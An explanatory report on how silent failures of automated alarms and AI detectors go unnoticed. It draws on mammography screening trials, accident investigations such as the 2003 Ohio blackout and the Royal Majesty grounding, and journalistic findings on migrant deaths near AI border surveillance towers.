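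The share of cancers detected at screening rose mainly because of the extra detections. The published rates imply about 338 cancers detected at screening with AI and 262 without it, and about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers might have appeared after the two years, and some might never have caused harm. Povyakalo and colleagues mention a long-standing debate about whether screening finds too many abnormalities that do not need treatment.

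### How both results can be true

The experiments measure harm on the cases that an aid misses. MASAI measures the net result over all cases, which combines any such harm with the benefit of the cancers that the AI helps radiologists find. Eleven fewer interval cancers could mean that radiologists found 11 more cancers in time and overlooked none because of the AI, or that they found 21 more and overlooked 10 because of it.

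Suppose the women in a screening programme have 1,000 cancers between them, and an AI marks 900 and misses 100. Without the AI, radiologists would miss 20% of the 900 and 50% of the 100, which are harder for people to see too. With it, they would miss only 12% of the marked cancers but 75% of the unmarked ones.

| | 900 cancers the AI marks | 100 cancers the AI misses | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
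| Missed by radiologists without AI | 180 | 50 | 230 |
| Missed by radiologists with AI | 108 | 75 | 183 |

An experiment on only the 100 cancers the AI did not mark would show that it raised the miss rate by half, although a trial of the whole programme would show 47 fewer missed cancers with the AI. If researchers chose 30 cancers, 20 of which the AI had missed, as Alberdi and colleagues did, radiologists would miss about 12 without the AI and 16 with it, so the AI would seem harmful overall.

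Let h be the AI's hit rate, g the fall in the radiologists' miss rate on cancers that it marks, and k the rise on cancers that it misses. The AI reduces the total number of missed cancers if hg is greater than (1 − h)k, which means:

h > k / (g + k)

Here g is 8 percentage points and k is 25, so the AI has to mark more than about 76% of cancers to do more good than harm. The prescribing experiment had a much lower break-even point. Correct alerts reduced missed errors by 40.8 points and absent alerts increased them by 28.7, so software that caught more than about 41% of the errors would have reduced the total number missed. The software caught half. Students using it missed about 44% of the unsafe drugs overall, compared with 49% without it, but in doing so they also left out many safe drugs.

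Better technology is not the only reason MASAI looks more favourable than the early experiments. AuntMinnie (2008) reported that in CADET II, a British trial, one reader with the older CAD software did about as well as two readers without it. An aid can therefore perform well across a whole programme even if it misleads people when it fails.

But people sometimes correct an AI's errors more often than another person's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second reading after either an AI or another person had given the first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI. Yet final accuracy was lower with AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI made more errors than the human first readers, flagging too many healthy women at the chosen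 threshold.

The invented programme has a good net result, but 25 women lose an early diagnosis while 72 others gain one. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi and colleagues argue that designers have to weigh the gain for some patients against the harm to others. A programme could reduce the harm by keeping two readers for the kinds of cancer that the AI often misses, but only if the people running it knew which kinds those were.

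The balance also holds only while the AI performs as it did in the trial. Suppose new X-ray equipment makes the invented AI overlook 200 of the cancers it used to mark, and the radiologists' miss rate on those cancers rises by the same 25 percentage points, from 20% to 45%. They would then miss 249 cancers with the AI, 19 more than without it. The only change they would see is more mammograms without a mark.

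## Kinds of silent failure and why operators do not notice them

Whether anyone can notice a silent failure depends largely on what has gone wrong. When software fails to mark a cancer on an X-ray, the radiologist can still find it by looking at the image. Many operators are less able to check, because the fault that silences the alert may also cut off the raw data, or because they may have no reason to look at the data.

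| What has gone wrong | What the operator could observe |
|---|---|
| The detector misses the event | The event itself, in the raw data. Other alerts keep arriving, so the system seems healthy. |
| The event lies outside the system's coverage | Nothing in the system's own data. Only another source, such as a phone call or a second sensor, can reveal the event. |
| The sensor or the alarm software has stopped | Frozen or outdated readings, and an absence of the alerts that normally arrive. |
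| Someone has switched the alert off | The setting itself and, at first, a sudden drop in false alarms. |
| The system issues an alert that never reaches the operator | Nothing at the operator's end. The sender's log contains an alert that nobody acknowledged. |

The experiments with mammograms and prescriptions studied detectors that missed the event. The other kinds of silent failure appear mostly in accident reports, often several in one accident. These reports can show how silent failures go unnoticed but not how often, because operators who notice a dead alarm in time rarely appear in them.

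### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout began in Ohio, where the electricity company FirstEnergy monitored its part of the grid from a control room. Software raised an alarm whenever a line disconnected automatically or a reading passed its limit. At 14:14 this software stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind it, and no more alarms appeared on the screens or in the log.

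Most of the control system kept working and still sent valid measurements to neighbouring companies, so FirstEnergy's operators could have followed the grid by scanning one display after another. They did not know they needed to, because the system was not set up to warn them when its alarms failed.

| Time | Event or cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 14:19–14:36 | Callers report that remote consoles have failed | Operators do not connect this with the alarms |
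| 14:32 | The neighbouring company AEP asks about a line that tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | Operators have no alarm for it and do not pursue it |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup; both send automatic pages to IT staff | IT staff do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and trips | Operators are unaware |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, and diagnostics show every process running | The alarms are still frozen, but nobody checks them with the operators |
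| 15:19 | AEP calls again to confirm the 14:27 trip | An operator answers that without alarms he sees no problem |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and trips | Operators are unaware |
| 15:35 | Power plants and another control centre report disturbances | Operators suspect a fault on someone else's system |
| 15:42 | A third line has just gone out of service | An operator tells IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |

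Nobody in the control room recognised a serious computer fault for 88 minutes. The Register (2004), drawing on the official investigation, reports that operators trusted their systems so much that they discounted phone calls about worsening conditions on their own grid.

The software had stopped, but other kinds of silent failure kept this hidden. The servers sent alerts about their own breakdown to people who did not pass them on. The Midwest ISO, which coordinated the grid across the region, did not monitor the first lost line as a key location, so its main monitoring tool did not cover the loss. It received circuit breaker alarms, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

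The North American Electric Reliability Council's final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". This is fair but incomplete. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into its lines, and its IT staff never asked the operators whether the alarms were working again. But the lack of alarms also took away the operators' chance to act. Investigators' modelling indicates that if FirstEnergy had cut power to enough customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, it would have kept in service a fourth line, whose loss set off the wider collapse.

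### A ship seventeen miles off course

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose within the first hour. The ship had no satellite position from 13:11 onward, and nobody noticed the fault in the 33 hours before the ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was injured.

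The ship had several safeguards against bad position data, and none of them worked:

1. Without satellites, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. This took no account of the wind and current that were pushing the ship west.
2. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters SOL and DR in small characters. It stood in the chart room behind the main console, where the officers probably could not hear it. It also had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.
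3. The receiver's output included a code marking the position as invalid. The autopilot software did not check this code, because its designers expected a receiver without satellites to send blanks or an unchanging position.
4. The autopilot had an alarm that sounded when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead-reckoning estimate. Both figures now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm could not sound.

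The officers had good reason to trust that last alarm. On earlier voyages, brief losses of signal had usually set it off, so they expected to hear it whenever the GPS data was bad. The NTSB calls their behaviour a *primary/backup inversion*, a term from a 1980 paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. The letters on the receiver were the primary sign of its condition and the alarm was a backup, but the officers relied on the alarm and stopped reading the letters.

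A few months before the accident, the cruise line had moved the antenna to reduce the interruptions, and the crew complained about them much less. With fewer alarms, silence became more normal. The move may also have contributed to the failure, because investigators found the antenna cable running where people could trip over it, though the NTSB could not determine whether anyone had.

On the last evening the officers had several chances to discover the error. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Sun glare kept him from identifying it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy about 15 miles from the right one. From about 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket, normally too far away to be seen from the shipping lanes. The second officer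 acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

The second officer also failed to find the next buoy, but told the captain that he had seen it. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, and the second officer again took no action.

To check the ship's position, the officer on watch plotted it on a paper chart every hour. But the officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the electronic map even when both were wrong. An independent radio system, Loran-C, showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them only about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the error by then. The NTSB concluded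 that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.

A depth alarm could have warned the crew perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding. Someone had left it at zero, the setting they used in harbour to stop it from sounding constantly. An officer could have discovered this by reading the setting, but he would have expected the alarm to be silent in deep water.

### An altitude warning switched off at Guam

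On Guam, the authorities deliberately switched off a warning. Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, crashed into a hill while approaching the island's airport on 6 August 1997, at about 01:42 local time according to NTSB's reconstruction of the flight. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to FAA's *Boeing 747-300*.

Air traffic controllers on Guam used a radar system with a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the investigation, describes how staff had restricted the warning to get rid of numerous false alarms. Settings prepared in March 1993 limited it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covers less than 4% of the area within its outer edge, so the warning was off in practically all the airspace around Guam.

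If the settings took effect soon after staff prepared them, controllers had worked without these alerts for about four years. Anyone there when the settings changed could have noticed the false alarms stop, and would have had reason to be pleased. Controllers who arrived later would have had no earlier period for comparison. Without checking the setting, no one could tell whether the warning had been switched off or had become very accurate.

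The crash is weaker evidence about people who depend on silence, because investigators attributed it mainly to the crew. NTSB (2000) cites the first officer's and flight engineer's failures to monitor and cross-check the captain's approach, and lists the captain's fatigue and inadequate training as contributing to those failures. It lists the inhibited warning and the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) failure to manage the system adequately as contributing factors in the crash. A working system would not have warned the pilots directly. According to NTSB's findings, the tower controller would have had to pass the alert to the crew, who would then have had to respond, so the pilots might have heard no warning even if the system had worked.

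### A take-off warning that did not sound in Madrid

On 20 August 2008, Spanair Flight 5022 crashed just after take-off in Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft, an MD-82, had a warning that should have sounded when they increased power for take-off with the flaps and slats retracted, but it stayed silent.

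Spain's accident investigation commission, the CIAIAC, concluded in its 2011 final report that the crew had failed to set the flaps and slats and that their checklists had not caught the omission. It could not establish why the take-off warning had failed. The failure may be linked to a fault the crew had noticed earlier that afternoon, when they returned to the stand because a temperature probe was overheating on the ground. The same relay controlled the probe's heater, which should work only in flight, and the take-off warning, which should work only on the ground. A relay stuck in its in-flight position would have turned the heater on and the warning off.

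Mechanics disconnected the heater, which the rules allowed because the flight did not need it. This stopped the overheating but also removed the only visible sign of a possible fault in the relay. The pilots could have tested the warning before departure, but Spanair's procedures required this test only before the first flight of the day.

The NTSB mentions a similar crash in Michigan in 1987, when a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off without the right flap and slat settings. It says the crew had apparently relied on the warning system instead of checking the settings themselves. "Apparently" is needed because a crew that simply forgot the flaps would leave the same evidence. In either case, a working alarm would have given the pilots a chance to stop.

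### Why operators dismissed the cues

In Ohio and on the Royal Majesty, people used the failed system to judge evidence that it had failed. When AEP reported a trip, FirstEnergy's operators looked for an alarm, found none and concluded that the report was wrong or did not concern them. When the second officer could not find a buoy, he looked at the GPS display, saw that the ship was on track and blamed the radar. Both checks would have been sensible if the system had been working, but they could not show whether it was.

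Each cue also had an ordinary explanation. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the alarm system is dead, and a neighbouring company calls about a trip that set off no alarm. Assume the chance of such a call in a given hour is 50% if the system is dead and 2% if it is working, in which case the caller is mistaken. The call is 25 times as likely if the system is dead, so it raises the odds of a dead system from 1:99 to 25:99, or a probability of about 20%.

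An operator who received only that call could reasonably think the caller was probably mistaken, although a 20% chance would still justify a quick check of the alarms. A second, independent call would raise the chance to about 86%, and a third to more than 99%. These figures are invented, but they show why operators need to combine the cues they receive. FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared what callers had told them. If three operators take one call each and don't tell the others, each can believe that the system is probably fine, even though the three calls together are overwhelming evidence that it is not.

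The cues seem clearer in hindsight than they were, because investigators can list them in order and leave out the routine calls and harmless oddities that came in between. That excuses some of the early responses in Ohio, but it does little to excuse the second officer. He had received several warnings in two hours, and checking the Loran-C or increasing the radar's range would have taken very little time.

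### False alarms show that a system is alive

An operator can also suspect a failure without any outside help if the usual alerts stop coming. Let q be the chance that the system was already dead when a quiet stretch began, and s the chance that a working system stays silent for one period. A dead system is always silent, so after n silent periods in a row:

P(dead | n silent periods) = q / [q + (1 − q)sⁿ]

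For the invented border tower, s is 0.9334, so a working tower has about a 3.2% chance of staying silent for 50 periods. Suppose an agent initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the tower is dead. After 50 silent periods, that chance rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.032), or about 62%.

If engineers cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% and left the hit rate at 88%, the tower would alert in 225 of 10,000 periods instead of 666. The same silence would then raise the agent's suspicion to only about 14%.

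| False-alarm rate | Chance that a working tower is silent for 50 periods | Chance that the tower is dead after 50 silent periods | Silent periods until it is more likely dead than working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 62% | 43 |
| 0.5% | 32% | 14% | 130 |
| 0% | 41% | 11% | 166 |

The better tower sends its agents 441 fewer false alarms in every 10,000 periods. But when it breaks down, the silence must last about three times as long before they have equally good reason to suspect a fault. The agency therefore needs another way to tell that the tower is running, such as a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence reveals a fault.

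The calculation assumes that alerts in different periods are independent, and that the tower is either dead or working for the whole stretch. Real alerts tend to cluster, since a windy night moves many bushes and people often cross in groups. If the original tower gave the same number of alerts, but in bursts lasting five periods, it would stay silent for 50 periods almost half the time even when working, and the chance that it was dead after such a silence would be only about 10%. An agent who knew how windy it was could judge this more accurately, because silence is stronger evidence of a dead tower on a gusty night than on a calm one.

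The result also depends on the initial suspicion. An agent who starts at 1% instead of 5% would reach only 24% after 50 silent periods with the original tower. Agents would also have to track the time since the last alert, which a person with dozens of feeds is unlikely to do.

When a warning like the one in Madrid stays silent, pilots learn almost nothing about whether it works. If a take-off warning had reason to sound once in 1,000 take-offs, a pilot who saw a 5% chance that it had failed should raise that estimate to only 5.2% after 50 silent take-offs. Pilots cannot learn from experience that such a warning has failed, so they have to test it.

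False alarms are also only limited evidence that a tower is working. An alert for a bush shows that the camera, the software and the link are running, but the software could lose its ability to recognise people and still produce false alarms as usual.

### Who notices when the alarm fails?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this question in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about the work that automation leaves to people. Her argument runs as follows:

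1. Even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.
2. Designers therefore have to leave the detection of rare faults to an automatic alarm.
3. The alarm can fail too, so someone has to notice when it is not working.

Alarm failures are rare, so people have trouble watching for them, just as they have trouble watching for the rare events the alarm was meant to detect. A second alarm that monitors the first can also fail silently, so someone would have to watch for that failure too.

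Bainbridge states the opening premise too strongly. Mackworth's participants got worse after half an hour, but they still detected about 74% of the signals. The airline pilots whom Casner and Schooler observed showed no steady decline, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that people with nothing else to do monitored well. A weaker version of the premise is enough for the argument, because most operators have other tasks and nobody in a control room can watch thousands of grid readings at once.

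Operators need an alarm, but it does not have to replace human watching. Suppose a person would catch 74% of events and an alarm 88%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss only about 3%. If the person stops watching because the alarm is there, the alarm alone misses 12%. The officers of the Royal Majesty had stopped watching in this way, relying on the alarm instead of reading the receiver.

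Bainbridge also doubted the common practice of making operators keep a log so that they stay attentive. She pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Twelve years later, the ship's officers copied coordinates every hour from a receiver displaying the letters DR, and all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

Someone or something has to watch the alarm, but the chain of watchers need not go on forever. Checking that an alarm is running is much simpler than detecting the events it is meant to report, so a machine can do it quite reliably. Suppose an alarm is dead 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and so is a separate device that checks it. If they fail independently, both are dead at once for less than one hour a year.

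The weak point of checks and backups is that they may not be independent of the systems they cover. The Royal Majesty's autopilot checked the GPS position against an estimate from the same instruments. At FirstEnergy, the alarm program moved to the backup server while still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Diagnostics after the restart confirmed that the programs were running but did not test whether they could produce an alarm. The result of a check also has to reach someone who will act on it, and FirstEnergy's automatic pages did not reach the operators.

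The company that made the Royal Majesty's autopilot had warned in its manual, which the NTSB quotes, that a navigator could lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. As a remedy, the company proposed automating the overseeing as well in the next stage of development.

### Missing feedback

In *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the main fault is poor feedback, not the amount of automation. A human copilot who had to correct more and more strongly for a drift to one side would probably mention it, but an autopilot makes the same corrections without any signal to the pilots, until it can correct no further and they suddenly have to take over.

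Norman gives the example of a China Airlines 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated for so long that the crew did not grasp the problem until the aircraft went out of control. The NTSB cites the same accident as a case of pilots failing to monitor their instruments. Both descriptions can be true, but the remedy under Norman's is to change the equipment, while the NTSB's suggests better training or more discipline, which had little effect in several of the experiments on automation bias.

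The Royal Majesty accident supports Norman's argument. When the receiver lost its satellite signal, the display at the central console kept showing the ship on its intended track, with no change that the officers could perceive. A prominent message there, or an alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it, would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. The NTSB recommended continuous alarms of this kind.

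Ohio is harder for Norman's argument to explain. FirstEnergy's operators got feedback from several people outside the control room and explained it away. They also had a continuous display of the sort he favours. Pen charts in the control room traced the power flowing through major lines, and a healthy trace always varied a little. While both servers were down, the paper kept scrolling but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

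## Automated surveillance in use: border towers, the Gaza fence and motorway radar

Investigators could reconstruct the Ohio blackout almost minute by minute from logs and recorded phone calls. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, has published no comparable record for its surveillance towers. Most of what the public knows about the towers' failures comes from journalists, who started from the places where people died and worked backwards.

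### From watching cameras to waiting for alerts

The US government has run towers and sensors along the border since the late 1990s. According to The Intercept (2023), people did most of the watching in the early versions. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* describes the operations room at the Border Patrol's station in Tucson, Arizona, where agents monitor feeds from hundreds of motion sensors, short-range cameras hidden in trees, and high-powered cameras on towers. Agents in such a room have to find people on the screens themselves, whereas with Anduril's towers, software searches for people and agents judge its alerts.

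CBP tested five Anduril towers in 2019 and made them a formal programme in 2020, according to ExecutiveBiz's *CBP Buys Over 200 Anduril Extended Range Sentry Towers in $363M Deal*. It has since deployed more than 350 of the standard model. Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* reports that Anduril is building more than 15 longer-range towers a month.

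These towers process images on site, so they can send an agent an alert with a picture of the object without streaming full video to a control room. This is useful in desert with poor data links, but the raw data may stay at the tower unless someone asks for it. An agent on an older system at least has the feed on a screen, even if it is one of dozens.

ExecutiveBiz reports that the longer-range model can detect, classify and track objects beyond five miles, and as far as 7.5 miles with an operator involved. If automatic detection ended at exactly five miles, about 56% of the area within 7.5 miles would lie beyond it, because area grows with the square of the distance. In that outer ring, the absence of an alert would not show that the area was clear unless an operator was watching.

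Published counts of the towers differ. Reason's *Homeland Security Is Spending $1 Billion on 'Autonomous' Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) gives 830, citing a June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Broze, in *Peter Thiel-Funded Company Anduril to Triple the Number of Autonomous Surveillance Towers*, also gives 830 but quotes the GAO as saying "803 fielded towers". CBP plans to add 1,497 towers to reach 2,300 by 2034, which implies 803 existing towers, so 830 is probably a typo with two digits swapped.

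The expansion will cost about $1 billion, funded by a spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025. The law requires all the new towers to have autonomous capabilities, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says the government also expects to upgrade older towers. EFF's account implies that if this happens, agents who now watch screens will increasingly wait for alerts instead.

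### Deaths within range of a tower

The fullest investigation of the towers is O'Donnell and Guo's *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (2026), part of a 15-month project by MIT Technology Review and the Times of San Diego. *Media Monitor* (2026), a series of news summaries from Newsroom America, describes the method:

1. The journalists collected records of nearly 4,000 deaths since 2015 that gave a precise enough location for the remains. More than 1,500 came from Texas, which has no statewide system for sharing such records, so they had to ask sheriffs county by county.
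2. They took the positions of about 600 towers from an EFF database and checked them against satellite images.
3. They used older satellite images to estimate when each tower went up. A medical examiner helped them estimate from the condition of the remains when each person had died, so that they could leave out deaths that came before the tower.
4. They analysed the terrain to see whether hills might have blocked the tower's view.

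They found more than 1,050 deaths within the advertised range of a tower, including more than 110 near Anduril towers since 2021. Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one death within range. Some towers had a view of only a tenth of the area they were supposed to cover, but most of the deaths were outside these blind spots. According to *Media Monitor*, a separate Times of San Diego analysis of deaths since 2022 found at least 138 cases within a tower's nominal range, and MIT Technology Review estimated that more than half of those people had probably been within the tower's field of view.

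The total is probably too low, because about 200 towers were missing from the database. It is also weak evidence of how often the towers fail. CBP puts towers where it expects people to cross, so some deaths would occur near them however well they worked. A count of deaths also leaves out the people whom agents find in time.

The number of deaths near Anduril's towers is not enough to work out how many people the software misses. Anduril says its standard towers have autonomously logged hundreds of thousands of crossings. Suppose the number is 200,000, each log is one person, and the software missed all 110 people who died near the towers. With a hit rate of 88%, the towers would have missed about 27,000 people, and about one in 250 of them would have died. With a hit rate of 99%, they would have missed about 2,000, and about one in 18 would have died. The second death rate seems high, but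 nobody knows the actual rate among people who cross undetected.

The only published estimate of the miss rate is the agents' figure of 10 to 15% for the towers' early years. Uno TV does not explain in its summary how the agents arrived at it. If they counted only the misses they had heard about, and those were half of all misses, the true rate would have been between 18 and 26%. The software may also have improved or deteriorated since then.

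### A man 360 feet from a tower

José Morales Bernal, 31, crossed into southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024 and walked through desert within range of three newly installed Anduril towers. O'Donnell and Guo write that his crossing should have set off a chain of alerts and responses.

According to VirasoroVirtual's *Torres de vigilancia con IA en la frontera de EE.UU* (2026), workers at a nearby landfill saw him that morning. Hours later they found him lying motionless in the sand, and only then called the Border Patrol. He was dead by the time agents arrived 45 minutes later. An autopsy found that he died of environmental exposure. *Media Monitor* puts his body 360 feet (about 110 metres) from the closest tower. VirasoroVirtual gives the distance as 360 metres, apparently by changing the unit without converting the number.

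A distance of 110 metres cannot explain a failure to detect a walking man. The software may have missed him, or it may have tracked him in the morning and sent an alert that nobody answered. The towers may also have lost him when he collapsed, because Anduril's system starts by detecting a moving object. No published test establishes how well the software detects people who are lying still, but if it does so poorly, it will be weakest at finding the people in most danger.

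In another case that fits that possibility, a 24-year-old woman died near an Anduril tower that, according to the terrain analysis, should have had a clear view of the spot. A patrol found her body by chance weeks later. The tower may have alerted agents while she was still walking, but it apparently prompted nobody to look for her afterwards.

Eighteen other people died that year in the same stretch of desert as Morales Bernal, within range of the same three towers. That number partly reflects how many people were crossing there. The Texas Tribune's *After El Paso joined Abbott’s border crackdown* (2025) connects a surge of deaths in the area with a Texas enforcement campaign that the city of El Paso joined in December 2022. The Border Patrol sector that covers New Mexico's whole border historically had among the fewest deaths, but by 2024 it was the deadliest, with 299 sets of remains reported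 between January 2023 and August 2024.

### Missed detections and unanswered alerts

A death near a tower can follow a failure at any of several points. People who had worked with the towers described most of these failures to the journalists, and Uno TV and *Media Monitor* summarise their accounts.

| What went wrong | What people described | What agents would have received |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Software classed groups of people as cattle or gave no alert for covered rafts | Silence |
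| Broken equipment | Cameras were out of order | Silence, or a blank screen |
| Lost track | A large group split up, or people passed from one tower's area to the next | An alert, then silence |
| Unanswered alert | Agents had too much other work to respond | An alert |
| Deliberate delay | Agents watched a group's route before intercepting it | An alert |

Only the first three can be silent failures. A lost track may be the most misleading, because the agent knows people were there. When the track ends, the agent might assume they turned back or moved into another tower's area, when they could be resting or in trouble.

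In some cases the authorities knew that people were in danger. A camera operator watched migrants fall into the river, and volunteers passed on the coordinates of lost people whom searchers later found dead. Two brothers had walked more than a kilometre within range of two AI towers when the younger one, aged 30, began to struggle for breath. His brother dragged him into the shade and eventually flagged down a helicopter, but the younger man had died by the time agents reached them. As in the case of Morales Bernal, it is unclear from the published account whether a tower had alerted anyone.

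Knowing which failure is most common helps operators decide what to fix. If agents can answer only half the alerts from the invented tower, which detects 176 of 200 crossings, they reach 88 people and fail to reach 112. The tower missed only 24 of those 112. Raising its hit rate from 88% to 95% would let agents reach seven more people, while enough staff to answer three-quarters of the alerts would let them reach 44 more.

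Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection. It added that terrain, obstacles and privacy limits set by CBP reduce the area a tower covers. It also suggested that some of the investigation's data were inaccurate, but did not identify which. Anduril is right that a death within range does not prove a miss. But the privacy limits create another gap, because a tower barred from watching an area will give no alert for anyone in it, and an agent could take the lack of an alert to mean that nobody is there.

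Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, replied that the towers use AI to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents. She said the agency judges the technology by its effect on detection, response, agents' safety and mission results. She did not address the deaths. CBP knows which alerts its agents received, so it could have used its own records to answer Anduril's point about missed detections.

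### Records that could settle the question

An investigator looking into a particular death would need the tower's alerts from around that time, the footage, and a log of what agents did. The Border Patrol does not disclose the alerts. Footage from Anduril's towers is kept for only 30 days unless someone has opened an investigation, so if a patrol finds a body after six weeks, the video of the person's last hours is already gone.

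*Media Monitor* reports that CBP is not required to investigate deaths as possible surveillance failures and has no process for doing so. The agency has been able to compare deaths with its tower records since at least 2015, but sources told the journalists that it had never done so. In 2017 the GAO found that the agency's data on when surveillance technology had led to an arrest were inaccurate and unreliable, and agents said that recording such cases was still a low priority.

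So CBP lacks good data on its successes as well as its misses. Dave Maass, director of investigations at EFF, told Reason that studies have never shown that the towers help monitor the border or deter illegal crossings. Earlier programmes did badly in audits. EFF quotes the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, as saying that the first network produced few arrests. DHS cancelled a later programme, SBInet, in 2011.

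Senior officials who decide how many towers to buy get the same one-sided feedback as agents. People who had overseen border security under the last four administrations told the journalists that deaths near the towers were rare or did not happen at all, and none could point to a government analysis. Oversight of the purchases has also been unsettled. In October 2025 DHS dissolved the office that supervised its large programmes, and by May 2026 it had re-formed at least part of it, according to the GAO report that Uno TV cites.

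Outsiders have little chance of filling the gap. *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes an artist, D.A. Gonzales, who photographs the AI cameras along the border and then files freedom-of-information requests to find out what they recorded of him. Gonzales knows when and where he stood in front of each camera, and investigators don't know that much about most people who died. Even so, his project has mainly shown how little the government will release.

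### Do agents depend on the alerts?

CBP and Anduril intend agents to depend on the towers. Anduril says that when its towers handle detection around the clock, agents can stop watching for crossings and do work that uses their law enforcement training. CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told Congress that the "smart wall" makes the most of the agency's agents, and in AP's *Trump administration’s $46 billion ‘smart wall’ races ahead on the US-Mexico border* (2026), officials say that the technology frees agents for other tasks. Once agents move to those tasks, they rely on the absence of an alert to mean that no one is crossing, whether or not they trust the tower.

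Very little evidence comes from agents themselves. The journalists interviewed more than 45 people, including current and former agents, but the published summaries cover what the towers miss and why agents do not always respond, not how often agents look at a feed without an alert or whether they look less than they did on older systems. No study has tracked agents' eye movements or counted their checks, as researchers have done with pilots.

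The agents who estimated a miss rate plainly did not believe that a silent tower always meant nobody was there. Agents who were too busy to answer every alert had even less time to check towers that sent none. These comments suggest that agents depend on alerts more because of workload than because of trust, but a few remarks to reporters cannot establish how common either kind of dependence is.

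In September 2025, the journalists began asking to interview serving CBP agents and agency leaders. Local officials in Big Bend, Texas, approved a visit in July 2026, but DHS headquarters then refused it.

In October 2024 NBC News reported that, according to an internal Border Patrol memo, about 150 of 500 cameras on the older border towers were out of service. The agency knew about these failures, so agents can treat a stretch with a dead camera as unwatched and send a patrol if one is available. If software instead fails to recognise people on a working camera, the stretch appears to be watched and empty.

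### When the number of alerts falls

AP reports that crossings are at their lowest in decades, which should mean fewer alerts. But alerts could also fall because people have found a way round the tower, or because the software has become worse at recognising them. The invented tower gives almost the same output in all three cases, so a fall in alerts does not establish that fewer people are crossing.

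| | Crossings in view | Hit rate | True alerts | False alarms | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 88% | 176 | 490 | 666 |
| 150 fewer people cross | 50 | 88% | 44 | 498 | 542 |
| 150 people go round the tower | 50 | 88% | 44 | 498 | 542 |
| The software deteriorates | 200 | 22% | 44 | 490 | 534 |

An agency that counted only alerts or arrests could report the same success each time. In the second row, there would actually be 150 fewer crossings. In the third, the 150 crossings would have moved to ground without a tower, and in the fourth, they would still be happening in front of the camera without triggering alerts.

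The current fall in crossings is probably real, since AP reports that it began before the latest expansion of the towers and attributes part of it to the wider immigration crackdown. But there is also evidence that migrants avoid the towers. Coda Story describes a peer-reviewed 2019 study by researchers at the University of Arizona and Earlham College that found towers and ground sensors in southern Arizona had pushed migrants onto more dangerous desert routes. The Conversation's *Crossing the US-Mexico border is deadlier than ever for migrants* also reports that the locations of remains show people moving to more remote and deadlier ground beyond the towers' reach.

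The more than 1,050 deaths within range of a tower do not contradict this research, because they were only about a quarter of the cases the journalists analysed. Most of the others were outside the range of any tower in the database, as would be expected if people were avoiding the towers, although some may have been near towers that EFF had not yet mapped. A tower can thus be associated with deaths in two ways, because people nearby may get no help and others may go further into the desert to avoid it. Geoff Boyce, a geographer at University College Dublin who studies the technology, told the journalists that it surely provides useful intelligence in some places, but is not as effective as the companies and the Border Patrol claim.

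A real fall in crossings could also change agents' habits. With 50 crossings instead of 200, the invented tower's positive predictive value drops from 26% to 8%, and its negative predictive value rises from 99.7% to 99.9%. Agents would have more reason to doubt the alerts and even less reason to check when there were none. If crossings later rose again, agents would still have the habits they formed when crossings were low.

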